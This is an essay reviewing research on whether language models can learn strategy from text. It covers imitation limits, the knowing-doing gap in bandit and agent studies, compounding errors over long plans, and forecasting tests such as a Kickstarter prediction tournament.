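In the 1890s, the evidence seemed to show that people would never fly, and Felin and Holweg argue that anyone who matched their beliefs to it would have given up. The scientist Joseph LeConte had pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and that the largest could barely take off. Otto Lilienthal, a German gliding pioneer, died after a crash in 1896. Samuel Langley's flying machine failed in front of a large audience nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

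The Wright brothers believed that flight was possible, and they studied how birds held their wings in a turn, whereas LeConte had considered only how much birds weighed. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. They asked the Smithsonian Institution for the records of earlier attempts and worked out why each had failed. When they found that Lilienthal's figures overstated lift, they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of many wing shapes themselves.

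Nobody could have designed the Wright brothers' aircraft from reading alone, because some of the measurements it depended on hadn't been made yet and some published ones were wrong. But the brothers could have learned much of their method from reading, since studying earlier failures, splitting up a problem and testing small models before large ones were all familiar ideas by 1900. A language model that had read the same records might have proposed the same research programme, even if it couldn't have predicted the wind tunnel results.

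The Wright brothers' example is compatible with the claim that any plan a person could devise without a groundbreaking experiment already follows from the written record, since a plan can include the experiments it needs. Even if that claim is true, a model may never find a brilliant plan, just as people needed centuries to find some theorems of geometry that follow from a few axioms. It may also find the plan among thousands of bad ones and not recognise it.

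Having a theory doesn't solve this problem for people either. Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they deliberately chose a case in which a seemingly delusional belief turned out to be correct, and that such beliefs are hard to tell from real delusions in advance. Inventors of perpetual-motion machines also ignored the experts. The Wright brothers differed from them partly because they ran cheap tests that could have shown they were wrong. This suggests that their ability to experiment mattered at least as much as their willingness to disagree.

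### Training a model only on old texts

Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model trained on everything people had written by 1633, the year the Catholic Church tried Galileo for defending the view that the Earth goes round the Sun. They expect the model to reject that view, because texts that put the Earth at the centre far outnumbered the others. It would be more likely to accept the astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, which was popular with educated people.

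A model of that kind would also have had to predict the writings of Copernicus and Galileo, including Galileo's reports of what he saw through his telescope. Its training text would therefore have contained the arguments on both sides and some of the best evidence. The thought experiment sets a test that most scholars alive in 1633 would also have failed, and it assumes that a model decides between the two sides by counting texts. That assumption is the point in dispute, and only an actual experiment could settle it.

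Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1900 and ask it how to build a flying machine, but the result would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1900 than developers now train on, so a poor answer might only show that the model was weak. A good answer might come from contamination, for example if a digitised book from 1890 included a modern introduction. The researchers would also know the answer and could hint at it in their questions, for example by asking about wing shapes rather than feathers. To guard against this, they could include other problems from the period that turned out to have no solution, such as building a perpetual motion machine. A model that confidently proposed plans for both machines would not have shown much judgement.

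For business strategy, it would be more practical to use a model with a recent training cutoff and look at strategies that companies invented afterwards. The model would be much stronger, and there would be less doubt about what it had read. But researchers would still need to include new strategies that failed, and would have to wait several years to find out which ones did.

### Ideas that need new concepts

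In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that imitation can't teach a model to keep learning as people do. When someone studies a new subject for months, their brain changes, so each idea they master helps them with the next. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so whatever it learns later has to come from the text in its context.

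Byrnes proposes training a model on text that contains no linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) or anything that developed from it. Researchers would then put linear algebra textbooks in the model's prompt and ask it difficult questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts the model would fail, and notes that nobody has run the experiment.

This prediction is based on how a model processes text. To produce each token, it passes the text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Many concepts build on others, just as someone has to understand matrices before they can understand eigenvectors. Byrnes thinks a model has too few layers to work through a chain of such concepts from the beginning, and would have to start again for every token. Its own notes wouldn't help, since they would only be more text about concepts it doesn't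 understand.

A commenter replied that the model could write a better explanation than the textbook's, in terms it already understands, and that its early layers could then learn the new concept quickly. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write such explanations, though the commenter accepted that this would be inefficient. Another commenter pointed to Sakana AI's work on quickly turning a document into changes to a model's parameters. Byrnes doesn't count that as the kind of open-ended learning that people do.

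It is hard to say who is right without the experiment. Byrnes points out that developers spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that models are more likely to fail on private software unlike anything on the internet. Both facts fit the theory, but they also fit a weaker one, in which models can learn new concepts from their context, but slowly and badly.

Developers could also train a model repeatedly on its own conclusions. Random mistakes might then cancel out, as they do among independent advisers. But a mistake the model made consistently would enter the next round of training and become harder to remove, unless something outside the model revealed it.

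If Byrnes is right, the limit would probably matter more for science than for most strategy. The iPhone went against several beliefs about phones, but a reader could understand the plan with concepts such as batteries, glass and software, which thousands of books explain. The limit would matter more for a plan that depended on an entirely new science. It might also matter more for a ten-year campaign, in which people develop their own understanding of an opponent and rely on it more each year.

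### New mathematics

The mathematics AI systems produced in 2026 is the strongest evidence that models can go beyond what people have written. In October, for example, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. No one had proved it before, so the model can't have recalled the proof from its training text.

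A new result can consist of old ideas. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* calls the AI results known when it was written "conceptually stale", including one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Ruthenis thinks these results were difficult and laborious to construct, but that the AI built them from known pieces using known approaches. Ruthenis saw nothing like AlphaGo's move 37, which astonished expert Go players.

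That description doesn't seem to fit all of the later work. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, said its proof contains a completely new construction. Even where Ruthenis is right, the sceptics' case is weakened, because no person had managed to put the known pieces of the Navier–Stokes result together, despite a million-dollar prize. Most successful business strategies also consist of known pieces, so a model that could assemble those equally well would be a formidable strategist.

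People can check a proof without acting on it, but they have to try a strategy to find out whether it works. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. That rate is impressive in mathematics, where a failed attempt uses only computing time and the effort of checking it. A company could not try 4,000 strategies to find the 9% that worked, because losses from the failures would bankrupt it early on.

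The models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their success how much they learned from reading. Their success may even support the view of people such as David Silver and Richard Sutton, who expect AI to surpass human knowledge mainly by learning from its own experience.

A computer can check some parts of a strategy too. It can confirm that a delivery schedule meets every deadline, or that a financing plan never leaves the company without cash if the sales forecast is right. A model could search through millions of unusual schedules and keep only those that pass. But the computer can't confirm that the sales forecast is right or that a rival won't change its prices in response. Forecasting tournaments test some of the judgement needed to predict such things, though mostly on questions that other people have thought to ask.

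## Why do models describe a good strategy and then fail to follow it?

In *CivBench*, models had a written playbook but often didn't do what it advised. Researchers call the difference between stating the right action and taking it the knowing-doing gap. The gap can appear in a single choice, but long plans add another problem. Each mistake changes the situation the model faces next, so a model that gets nearly every step right can still end up far from its plan.

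### When to try something new

The best-known measurement of the gap uses a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among several coloured buttons. Each press gives a random reward, and each button has its own average, which the player doesn't know. If the player sticks with the best button so far, they may never find a better one, but exploring wastes presses on bad buttons. A company deciding whether to test a new market has a similar problem.

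The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule is a good way to balance the two. Before each press, the player gives every button a score and presses the one with the highest:

score = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large for a button the player has rarely tried. After 20 presses, the scores might look like this:

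| Button | Average reward | Presses | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 14 | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 5 | 1.09 | 1.59 |
| C | 0.3 | 1 | 2.45 | 2.75 |

The rule picks C because a single press gives little evidence about it, whereas a greedy player would press A, which has the best average. If C kept yielding 0.3, the rule would pick it three times in a row and then switch to B. An unpressed button has an infinite bonus, so the rule tries every button at least once.

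Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this problem in Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. To measure the knowing-doing gap, they told the largest model to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It made 50 presses in each of 64 bandits. They counted its reasoning as correct if it identified the right button, even if the arithmetic was slightly off.

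The model reasoned correctly 87% of the time, but it then made a greedy choice in 64% of those cases according to the paper's introduction, or 58% according to its detailed results. In the detailed results, the model pressed the right button only 21% of the time.

In one published response, the model had pressed green seven times and blue four times. It gave the other buttons infinite scores and called them a high priority. Then it pressed green, explaining that green's score was "high enough to warrant another try".

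The 64% figure reflects this kind of mistake. Schmied and colleagues called a choice greedy if it had the highest UCB score among the buttons already tried. Such a choice could be wrong only while a button remained untried, so the figure measures how often the model passed over options it had never tested. Passing over untested options would be a serious fault in a strategist, but it is narrower than a general inability to act on what one knows.

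The models also explored too little when nobody told them to use the rule. With ten buttons and 50 presses, the two larger models tried about 65% of the buttons and the smallest tried 40%. When one button appeared again and again in its history, the smallest model nearly always pressed it, even if another had given higher rewards. The researchers suspect that this comes from pretraining, because continuing a repeated pattern is often a good way to predict text.

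### What narrows the gap

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on the two smaller models, rewarding reasoning that led to button presses with high rewards. Both models' total reward came closer to what they would have got by always pressing the best button. The smallest model also tried more of the buttons, with the share rising by 12 percentage points. Its average score at noughts and crosses against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1.

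The retrained models still explored less than they should have. The researchers measured the gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model and reported these improvements only for the smaller ones. *PaperGuide* (2026) gives a more direct comparison of two 7-billion-parameter models. When its reasoning was correct, Qwen 2.5-7B chose the right option 41.6% of the time, while a model trained as a paper-reading agent did so 50.3% of the time. Both reasoned correctly in fewer than a fifth of cases, so the bigger problem for models of this size was that they usually didn't know the right choice.

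A much simpler change also helped Gemma. When Schmied and colleagues made the models press every button once at the start, the largest model nearly matched the UCB rule. It could evidently use information about the options but was bad at gathering it.

The researchers also trained a model to imitate 32,000 runs of a program that followed the UCB rule. The model did about as well as the rule itself, whether or not the runs included the program's calculations. So a model can learn to act well from records alone, at least in a simple problem, if the records show someone applying the rule over and over.

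Strategy textbooks explain principles and memoirs describe some decisions, but few documents state a rule and then apply it to fifty decisions in a row. This may be why a model can learn to explain a rule much better than it learns to use one. That explanation would fit the finding by Cook and colleagues that models learned more from a program's code after training on other programs together with their results.

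*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a workaround in which the model writes its method as a program and an ordinary computer runs it. This would solve the button problem, but it would help much less with advice such as "attack when your rival is overextended", because someone still has to judge whether the rival is overextended.

### Do newer models have the same problem?

Gemma 2 came out in 2024. Schmied and colleagues expected larger models to behave similarly but didn't test the leading ones. Two papers from October 2026 tested newer systems for the gap.

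Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested 17 fast systems that pick an action from a list without writing any reasoning, and compared them with GPT-6.1, an OpenAI model that reasons first. They asked what the system should do next in 19,663 situations from text games, customer service, web browsing and other tasks. They also asked factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked or what the system was carrying.

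For each of the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. The share was highest for GPT-6.1, the most accurate system, which chose the correct action 88.4% of the time.

That share is misleading because it can rise as models improve even if the gap doesn't grow. A system that reads almost everything correctly will make most of its mistakes after reading correctly. GPT-6.1 had all the facts right in 94% of situations, so if reading correctly made no difference to its choices, 94% of its mistakes would have followed correct reading. A more useful measure is how often a system chooses badly when it has the facts right. That rate is 21% for JEV, a fast commercial system, 17% for Gemma-4-31B, and just over 10% for GPT-6.1.

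Even 10% is probably too high, because the answer key was sometimes too strict. In the three simulated environments, Li and colleagues could calculate the consequences of each choice exactly. When GPT-6.1 read the situation correctly but its action was marked wrong, the action was in fact as good as the answer key's in 34% of cases in a household simulator and 96% in a cooking game.

A system might also choose badly because it missed something the factual questions didn't cover. To rule this out, one experiment used 1,200 generated situations in which the first applicable rule in a numbered list decided the correct action. JEV could answer questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly, and it always chose correctly when it received those facts as a short list. When the same facts were scattered through a history of events, it chose correctly only 79% of the time. In half of its mistakes,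 it skipped the right rule and applied a later one whose condition was also true. Its accuracy rose to 97% when it was also given its own answers to the factual questions.

GPT-6.1 got 93% of these choices right from the scattered history, and most of its mistakes came from misreading a fact. Writing out its reasoning seems to have largely closed the gap here. But following a numbered list is very different from strategy. In household tasks without one, JEV gained only about 5 percentage points from a summary of the relevant facts, and 16 from being told the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object it needed. In 37% of its mistakes on these tasks, JEV chose an action that didn't serve the right sub-goal, even though it could give that sub-goal and the right facts when asked separately.

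In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, turns reasoning into action. The model had to move around a small text map to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then tried to move that way.

To measure the problem more generally, the researchers estimated which position the model's internal activity represented as its current one, and inferred from its moves the value it assigned to each position. Their belief-action gap is the difference in expected value, under these estimates, between the best move and the move the model chose. Over 3,194 moves, the gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first.

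Those numbers are rough, because the inferred values correctly predicted only 29% of new moves before the model reasoned and 45% afterward, compared with 25% for a random guess among four directions. A poor estimate of what the model values could make a consistent move look inconsistent.

In another experiment, which doesn't depend on the estimates, they gave the model one map together with the beginning of reasoning it had written about a different position. On average, the model assigned a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that reasoning had led to, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made in the position shown. So what a model writes about a situation strongly affects what it does, even when the writing doesn't fit the situation. This helps explain why reasoning narrows the gap, but it also means that a fluent wrong analysis can outweigh accurate information in the prompt.

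Reasoning before acting seems to make the gap between describing a good strategy and following it much smaller without removing it. But neither paper tested anything like a business plan, and Li and colleagues examined only single decisions.

### Small mistakes in a long plan

Even a low error rate per step can make a mistake likely over a long task. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and its mistakes are independent, the probability that it completes 500 steps without one is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. With a mistake on 0.1% of steps, the probability is about 61%.

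*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reverses this calculation. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest plan it can complete without a mistake half of the time is about ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps for a model that is right 99% of the time and 693 for one that is right 99.9% of the time. An improvement that looks tiny on a short test can therefore allow a model to complete plans ten times as long.

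The formula assumes that the error rate stays the same and that one mistake ruins everything. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that required no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model, almost never got the first step wrong, but when it had to answer without reasoning, it had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth step without an error.

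The models became less accurate as they went on, partly because of their own earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into a model's record of its previous answers, the model made more new mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness. The researchers suggest that it comes from learning to predict text, since a document that already contains several errors is likely to contain more.

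Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when all of their previous answers were wrong. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy when it was given all the words at once. So models can follow a long plan when every step is simple and the same. But in business or war, a mistake also changes what the next step should be.

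### Mistakes that lead somewhere new

Suppose a model learns to negotiate by imitating an expert who never offends anyone. If the model offends the other side, its examples don't cover the situation. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from those examples.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps and a bad step costs at most 1. In situations that the expert encounters, the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε. If J is the expected total cost, then

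J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The learner has up to T chances to make its first mistake, and each could spoil up to T steps, which gives the T². With 500 steps and a mistake on one in a thousand, the learner could fail at as many as 250 extra steps on average, compared with 0.5 if each mistake spoiled only its own step. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the worst case, until the learner is failing at every step.

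Some tasks really are as unforgiving as the proof implies. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example that resembles text prediction. A program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, and is wrong 1% of the time. When it has to continue from its own output, a mistake makes the following items wrong too, until a second mistake cancels the first. Over 500 items, the paper's formula gives about 226 mistakes instead of 5.

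The damage is much smaller if mistakes are easy to repair. Let u be the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most uTε. If u is 5, the extra cost for the 500-step task is at most 2.5. But here ε must be the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, which the expert's records may not cover. Their method, DAgger, covers those situations by asking the expert what they would have done in each one the learner reaches, which is essentially the approach Ortega and colleagues describe.

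*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that questioning such an expert gives a learner no advantage over plain imitation in the worst case, which includes tasks where nobody can undo a mistake.

For years, many researchers took the T² as a sign that imitation was a poor way to learn long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this was too pessimistic. They analysed a learner that assigns probabilities to actions and pays a logarithmic penalty, the same kind that developers use in pretraining. If it has seen n complete demonstrations, the reward it loses compared with the expert is at most proportional to

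R log|Π| / n

where R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of different ways of acting that the learner could adopt. The older analysis had an extra factor of T. If every step can earn a reward, R itself grows with T, so a task ten times as long needs ten times as many demonstrations where the older bound required a hundred times as many. If the total reward stays the same however long the task is, a longer task needs no more demonstrations at all.

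The improvement is possible because a long demonstration contains more information. A program that would depart from the expert somewhere in 500 steps assigns a low probability to the expert's action at that step, and the logarithmic penalty for this is large. Foster and colleagues also trained programs to control a simulated walking robot and play an Atari game, and found that longer tasks didn't make imitation worse.

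Their result holds only if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the learner is capable of doing exactly what the expert does. When experts vary, the error can again grow as T². The written record doesn't meet these conditions. Its strategists disagree with each other and often knew things that the text doesn't mention, and most accounts leave out nearly all the steps. So the theorem refutes the argument that imitation must fail on long plans, but it gives little reason to expect that imitating memoirs will succeed.

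### Why records of recovery would help

If a learner goes wrong mainly because its examples never show anyone recovering from a mistake, examples of recovery should help more than further examples of plans that went smoothly. They would lower the learner's error rate after a mistake, as DAgger does by asking an expert what to do. They might also weaken the tendency to follow one error with another, because in a document where someone notices a mistake and fixes it, the model has to predict the correction. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, Chinchilla also did worse when its examples never showed repeated failure.

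The written record probably contains more recoveries than most sets of demonstrations, since people like to write about trouble. Military histories describe armies that retreated and regrouped, and reports on software outages usually explain how engineers restored service. But accounts of business turnarounds are also subject to survivorship bias, so a model could learn from them that a desperate gamble is the right response to a setback.

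Authors also tend to leave out small corrections. A published plan doesn't show the earlier drafts, and a memoir rarely mentions a wrong figure that a colleague caught the same afternoon. A model carrying out a long plan probably needs to make corrections like these most often.

Models also make mistakes that people rarely make, such as walking into a wall they have just described. Few documents show how to recover from such mistakes, because few people have needed to. The most useful records would therefore start from the model's own mistakes, and collecting them requires letting the model act, as reinforcement learning does.

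A model might need fewer such records if it could work out the consequences of a step before taking it. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, which had to answer questions by following links through a network of facts. When the model chose each link by how promising it looked at the time, it usually went wrong within the first few steps and rarely recovered. When it first explored where each link led, it made its first mistake later and recovered much more often. But this exploration relied on an accurate map of the network, and no company has such a map of how its rivals will respond.

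## How well do models predict which plans will succeed?

A model that invents plans has to pick out the few good ones before anyone carries them out. Strategy also involves thinking of plans, carrying them out and changing them when rivals respond. But judging plans is one of the easier parts to test, because the judgements are predictions that can be checked against later events.

### What makes a test fair

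Some early studies compared models' judgements with those of experts. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) describes a study in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote its own versions of ten business plans that founders had submitted to a European startup accelerator, a programme that funds and advises new companies. Investors were at least as interested in these versions as in the originals. In a second study, a model's ratings of plans from a startup competition tended to agree with those of experienced investors. *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 60 business models each. A language model's single ratings were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many ratings tended to resemble the experts' rankings.

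The startup competition study found a correlation of 52% between the model's ratings and the investors'. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, object that the model may have learned investors' opinions, including the mistaken ones, by reading a great deal of what they write. Without knowing how the ventures turned out, nobody can tell whether the model or the investors were right.

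Researchers can test a model on old ventures with known outcomes, but the model may have read about those outcomes. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't work reliably, because models can't tell well enough when they learned something. Researchers can also remove names, as some do in business simulations, but a model may still recognise a famous case.

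Another common safeguard is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier events, it may be remembering the answers. But it could also do better because its training text covers that period well, while its knowledge of the world goes out of date after the cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) shows the check failing for five leading models on questions about events after their cutoffs, where they could not have memorised the answers.

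Researchers who write questions after the event can also give away the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down and then gets less news coverage. Questions written from later news will therefore be less often about that company and more often about the survivors. A model that expects every company to survive would score too well on such a test. Limiting a model's web searches to old pages doesn't fully prevent it from seeing hints of the answer. One date-limited search returned an article on how the US Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of what happened on 6 January 2021.

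All these problems disappear if the model predicts the outcome before it happens. But researchers then have to wait for the result, so most such tests use events that resolve within weeks or months.

### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde ran a test of this kind on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to projects that haven't yet made their product. They chose the 30 projects closing soonest among American technology projects that had a funding goal of at least $10,000 and had launched after every model's training cutoff. The sample included failures as well as successes, and six of the 30 projects raised less than $100. They collected all the predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025 and published them before they knew the results.

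Everyone judged the same summaries of about 500 words, which described each product, its team and its risks but left out the project's name and how much it had raised so far. Each of the 19 models compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. In each comparison, the model wrote a short analysis and then chose the project it thought would raise more. Each model's ranking was based on how many comparisons each project won.

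The researchers also recruited 368 employed Americans with management experience, and kept 346 after excluding those who seemed to have used AI or who failed attention checks. Each manager compared three pairs of projects, and the researchers combined all the managers' choices into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects from printed summaries, on camera and without technology.

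The main measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of projects and d is the difference between a project's predicted and actual rank. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives 0 on average. With 30 projects, a score of 0.74 means a typical error of about 6 places, compared with about 9 for a score of 0.45 and 12 for a random ranking.

| Who ranked the projects | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
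|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The last column shows how much money an evaluator's five favourites raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly beat the managers (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor was less certain (p = 0.063). That comparison also favoured the models, because it set the best of 19 models against the best of only three investors, and the top model out of 19 was probably a little lucky. When Csaszar and colleagues retested only the models on 26 later projects, Gemini's score fell to about 0.63, while a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 0.69. The second set was harder because more of its projects raised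 almost nothing and were difficult to rank. Both scores were still well above the best investor's score on the first set.

### How much the Kickstarter result shows

Part of the task was easy for anyone who knew that physical products usually raised more on Kickstarter than software did. Of the 30 projects, 13 were physical products and 17 were apps, websites or other software. Always picking the physical product, and tossing a coin when both projects were of the same kind, would have put about 69% of the pairs in the right order, slightly more than the best investor did. Such a rule is easy to find once the results are in, but this one would also have got about 67% right on the second set of projects. Gemini's 79% suggests that it could judge more than the type of product, though its lead over the investors may partly reflect training on more text about what sells on such sites than they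 had read.

The money column depends heavily on two projects. A modular vacuum cleaner and a ring for controlling a computer raised 78% of the top five's total, so evaluators did well if they had both among their favourites and badly otherwise. The managers did well on this measure, although their overall ranking was poor. An investor who could back only five projects would have done better following the managers than following the best of the three professionals.

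GPT-5 wrote the summaries, and versions of GPT-5 then competed in the tournament. The summaries may have kept details that are useful to a language model and dropped others that a person would have noticed in the photographs or video. Real investors can also go beyond a 500-word summary by trying a prototype, calling the founder's last employer or asking for more figures. The best models judged these summaries better than the people did, but people might narrow the gap if they could investigate for themselves.

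The amount pledged is also an incomplete measure of success. One app attracted $13,172 in pledges and so ranked above a tool organiser with $12,869. But Kickstarter collects pledges only when a project reaches its goal, so the app received nothing because its goal was $25,000, while the organiser passed its goal of $10,000. Even a fully funded project may deliver its product late, lose money on every sale or never deliver. The tournament tested whether models could predict what backers would find appealing, and a model that has learned from a lot of advertising and customer comments should be good at that.

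The models' performance varied widely. Anthropic's Claude models were among the leading systems of the time but came near the bottom, and the smallest of three Gemma models beat the largest. With only 30 projects, chance could explain many of these differences. Csaszar and colleagues found that performance correlated more strongly with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert reasoning, than with scores on tests of general knowledge or programming. They take this as a sign that predicting a venture's success requires reasoning more than recall. That is plausible, but several of the 19 models were variants of GPT-5, so they provide less evidence than 19 unrelated models would.

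Combining evaluators hardly helped. Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, which was worse than Gemini alone, and no larger group beat it either. Models from the same family made very similar mistakes, so averaging removed few of them. If the errors of n forecasts have a correlation of r with one another, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.9 are therefore worth about 1.1.

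### Forecasting events in general

Forecasting tournaments cover far more questions than the Kickstarter test, though few of them are about plans. The best known are on Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems estimate the probability of future events. In September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, the first time an AI had won. The questions included the price of oil and whether an American state would restrict data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One man built the winning system in less than 150 hours for about $2,000. However, according to the article, the cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions look only about four months ahead.

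FutureEval, another Metaculus series, makes a stricter comparison. Ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems, which can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus then combines the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast, and does the same for the ten systems that scored best on other questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the professional team led by about 20 points per question. Its lead fell to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). This makes a gap as large as the one in 2025 very unlikely, but doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system in the summer.

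A third, weaker comparison points the same way. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, by July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, also objects in *Not So Fast* that if an AI relies on market prices, its forecasts will follow the market even when the market overreacts to news. The company has a commercial interest here, but its objection is reasonable because copying a good price takes much less skill than working one out.

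This is all rather indirect evidence about what models learn from the written record. The leading systems search the news and often combine several models, and some developers train models on past forecasting questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, attributes the systems' success largely to speed. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He used to think models would struggle because they lack the tacit knowledge people get from living, but he now thinks forecasters often rely on judgement based on that knowledge only because they don't have time for a full analysis.

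Histories and old news contain the cases a forecaster needs to work out how often something happens, which is encouraging for the idea that models can learn strategy by reading. Those cases help less when nothing similar has happened before. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year at 5%, and AI then solved one. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress for several years running. Strategists may face the same difficulty when a new technology or an unusual rival makes past cases a poor guide.

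### From predicting events to choosing actions

In these tests, the forecaster does nothing to bring about the outcome. A strategist needs to know what would happen if they acted, and a good forecaster may not be able to tell them. Physical products raised more than apps on Kickstarter, so it is sensible to bet on them, but that doesn't mean the founder of a struggling app should switch to making a gadget. The teams that made gadgets may also have had working prototypes or money for advertising, and those could be why they raised more. A model can win the tournament without resolving this confounding, which Pearl warned about.

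Some forecasters are trying to close this gap with conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 essay by Scott Alexander, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on conditional questions, though they had no up-to-date measurement. The British company Cassi replied that it was fairly confident in its conditional forecasts and already sold them to institutions, as Alexander noted in *Open Thread 461*. Those sales suggest demand, but only a comparison with outcomes would show whether the forecasts are accurate.

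Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone who has to act. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. The answer might be yes because a bad economy helped them win. One remedy is to have the AI make a separate forecast for every combination of the other factors, such as whether the economy was already weak or the country was at war, and then compare forecasts that differ only in the election result. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for a machine. Like comparing the shop's weeks within each season, this works only if the list includes every factor that matters.

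Nobody can rerun an election to check a forecast of how a different action would have changed the result. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore plans to test AI forecasts in Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times to measure the effect of the change, then compare it with the AI's forecast. The world is much more complicated than Freeciv, but the experiment could show how much accuracy a system loses when it goes from predicting events to predicting the effects of actions.

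A good judge of plans would still be very useful to a planner. Suppose that the values of 30 plans follow a bell curve, and a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.74 with the true values. The top-scoring plan will then be about 1.5 standard deviations better than average, compared with 0.4 for a judge with a correlation of 0.19. This assumes that the judge didn't help write the plans. A model that judges its own plans may make the same mistake in both roles. If it wrongly predicts that customers will pay for a feature, it will include the feature in the plan and then give the plan a high score. The Kickstarter test couldn't reveal this problem, because people had designed all the projects.

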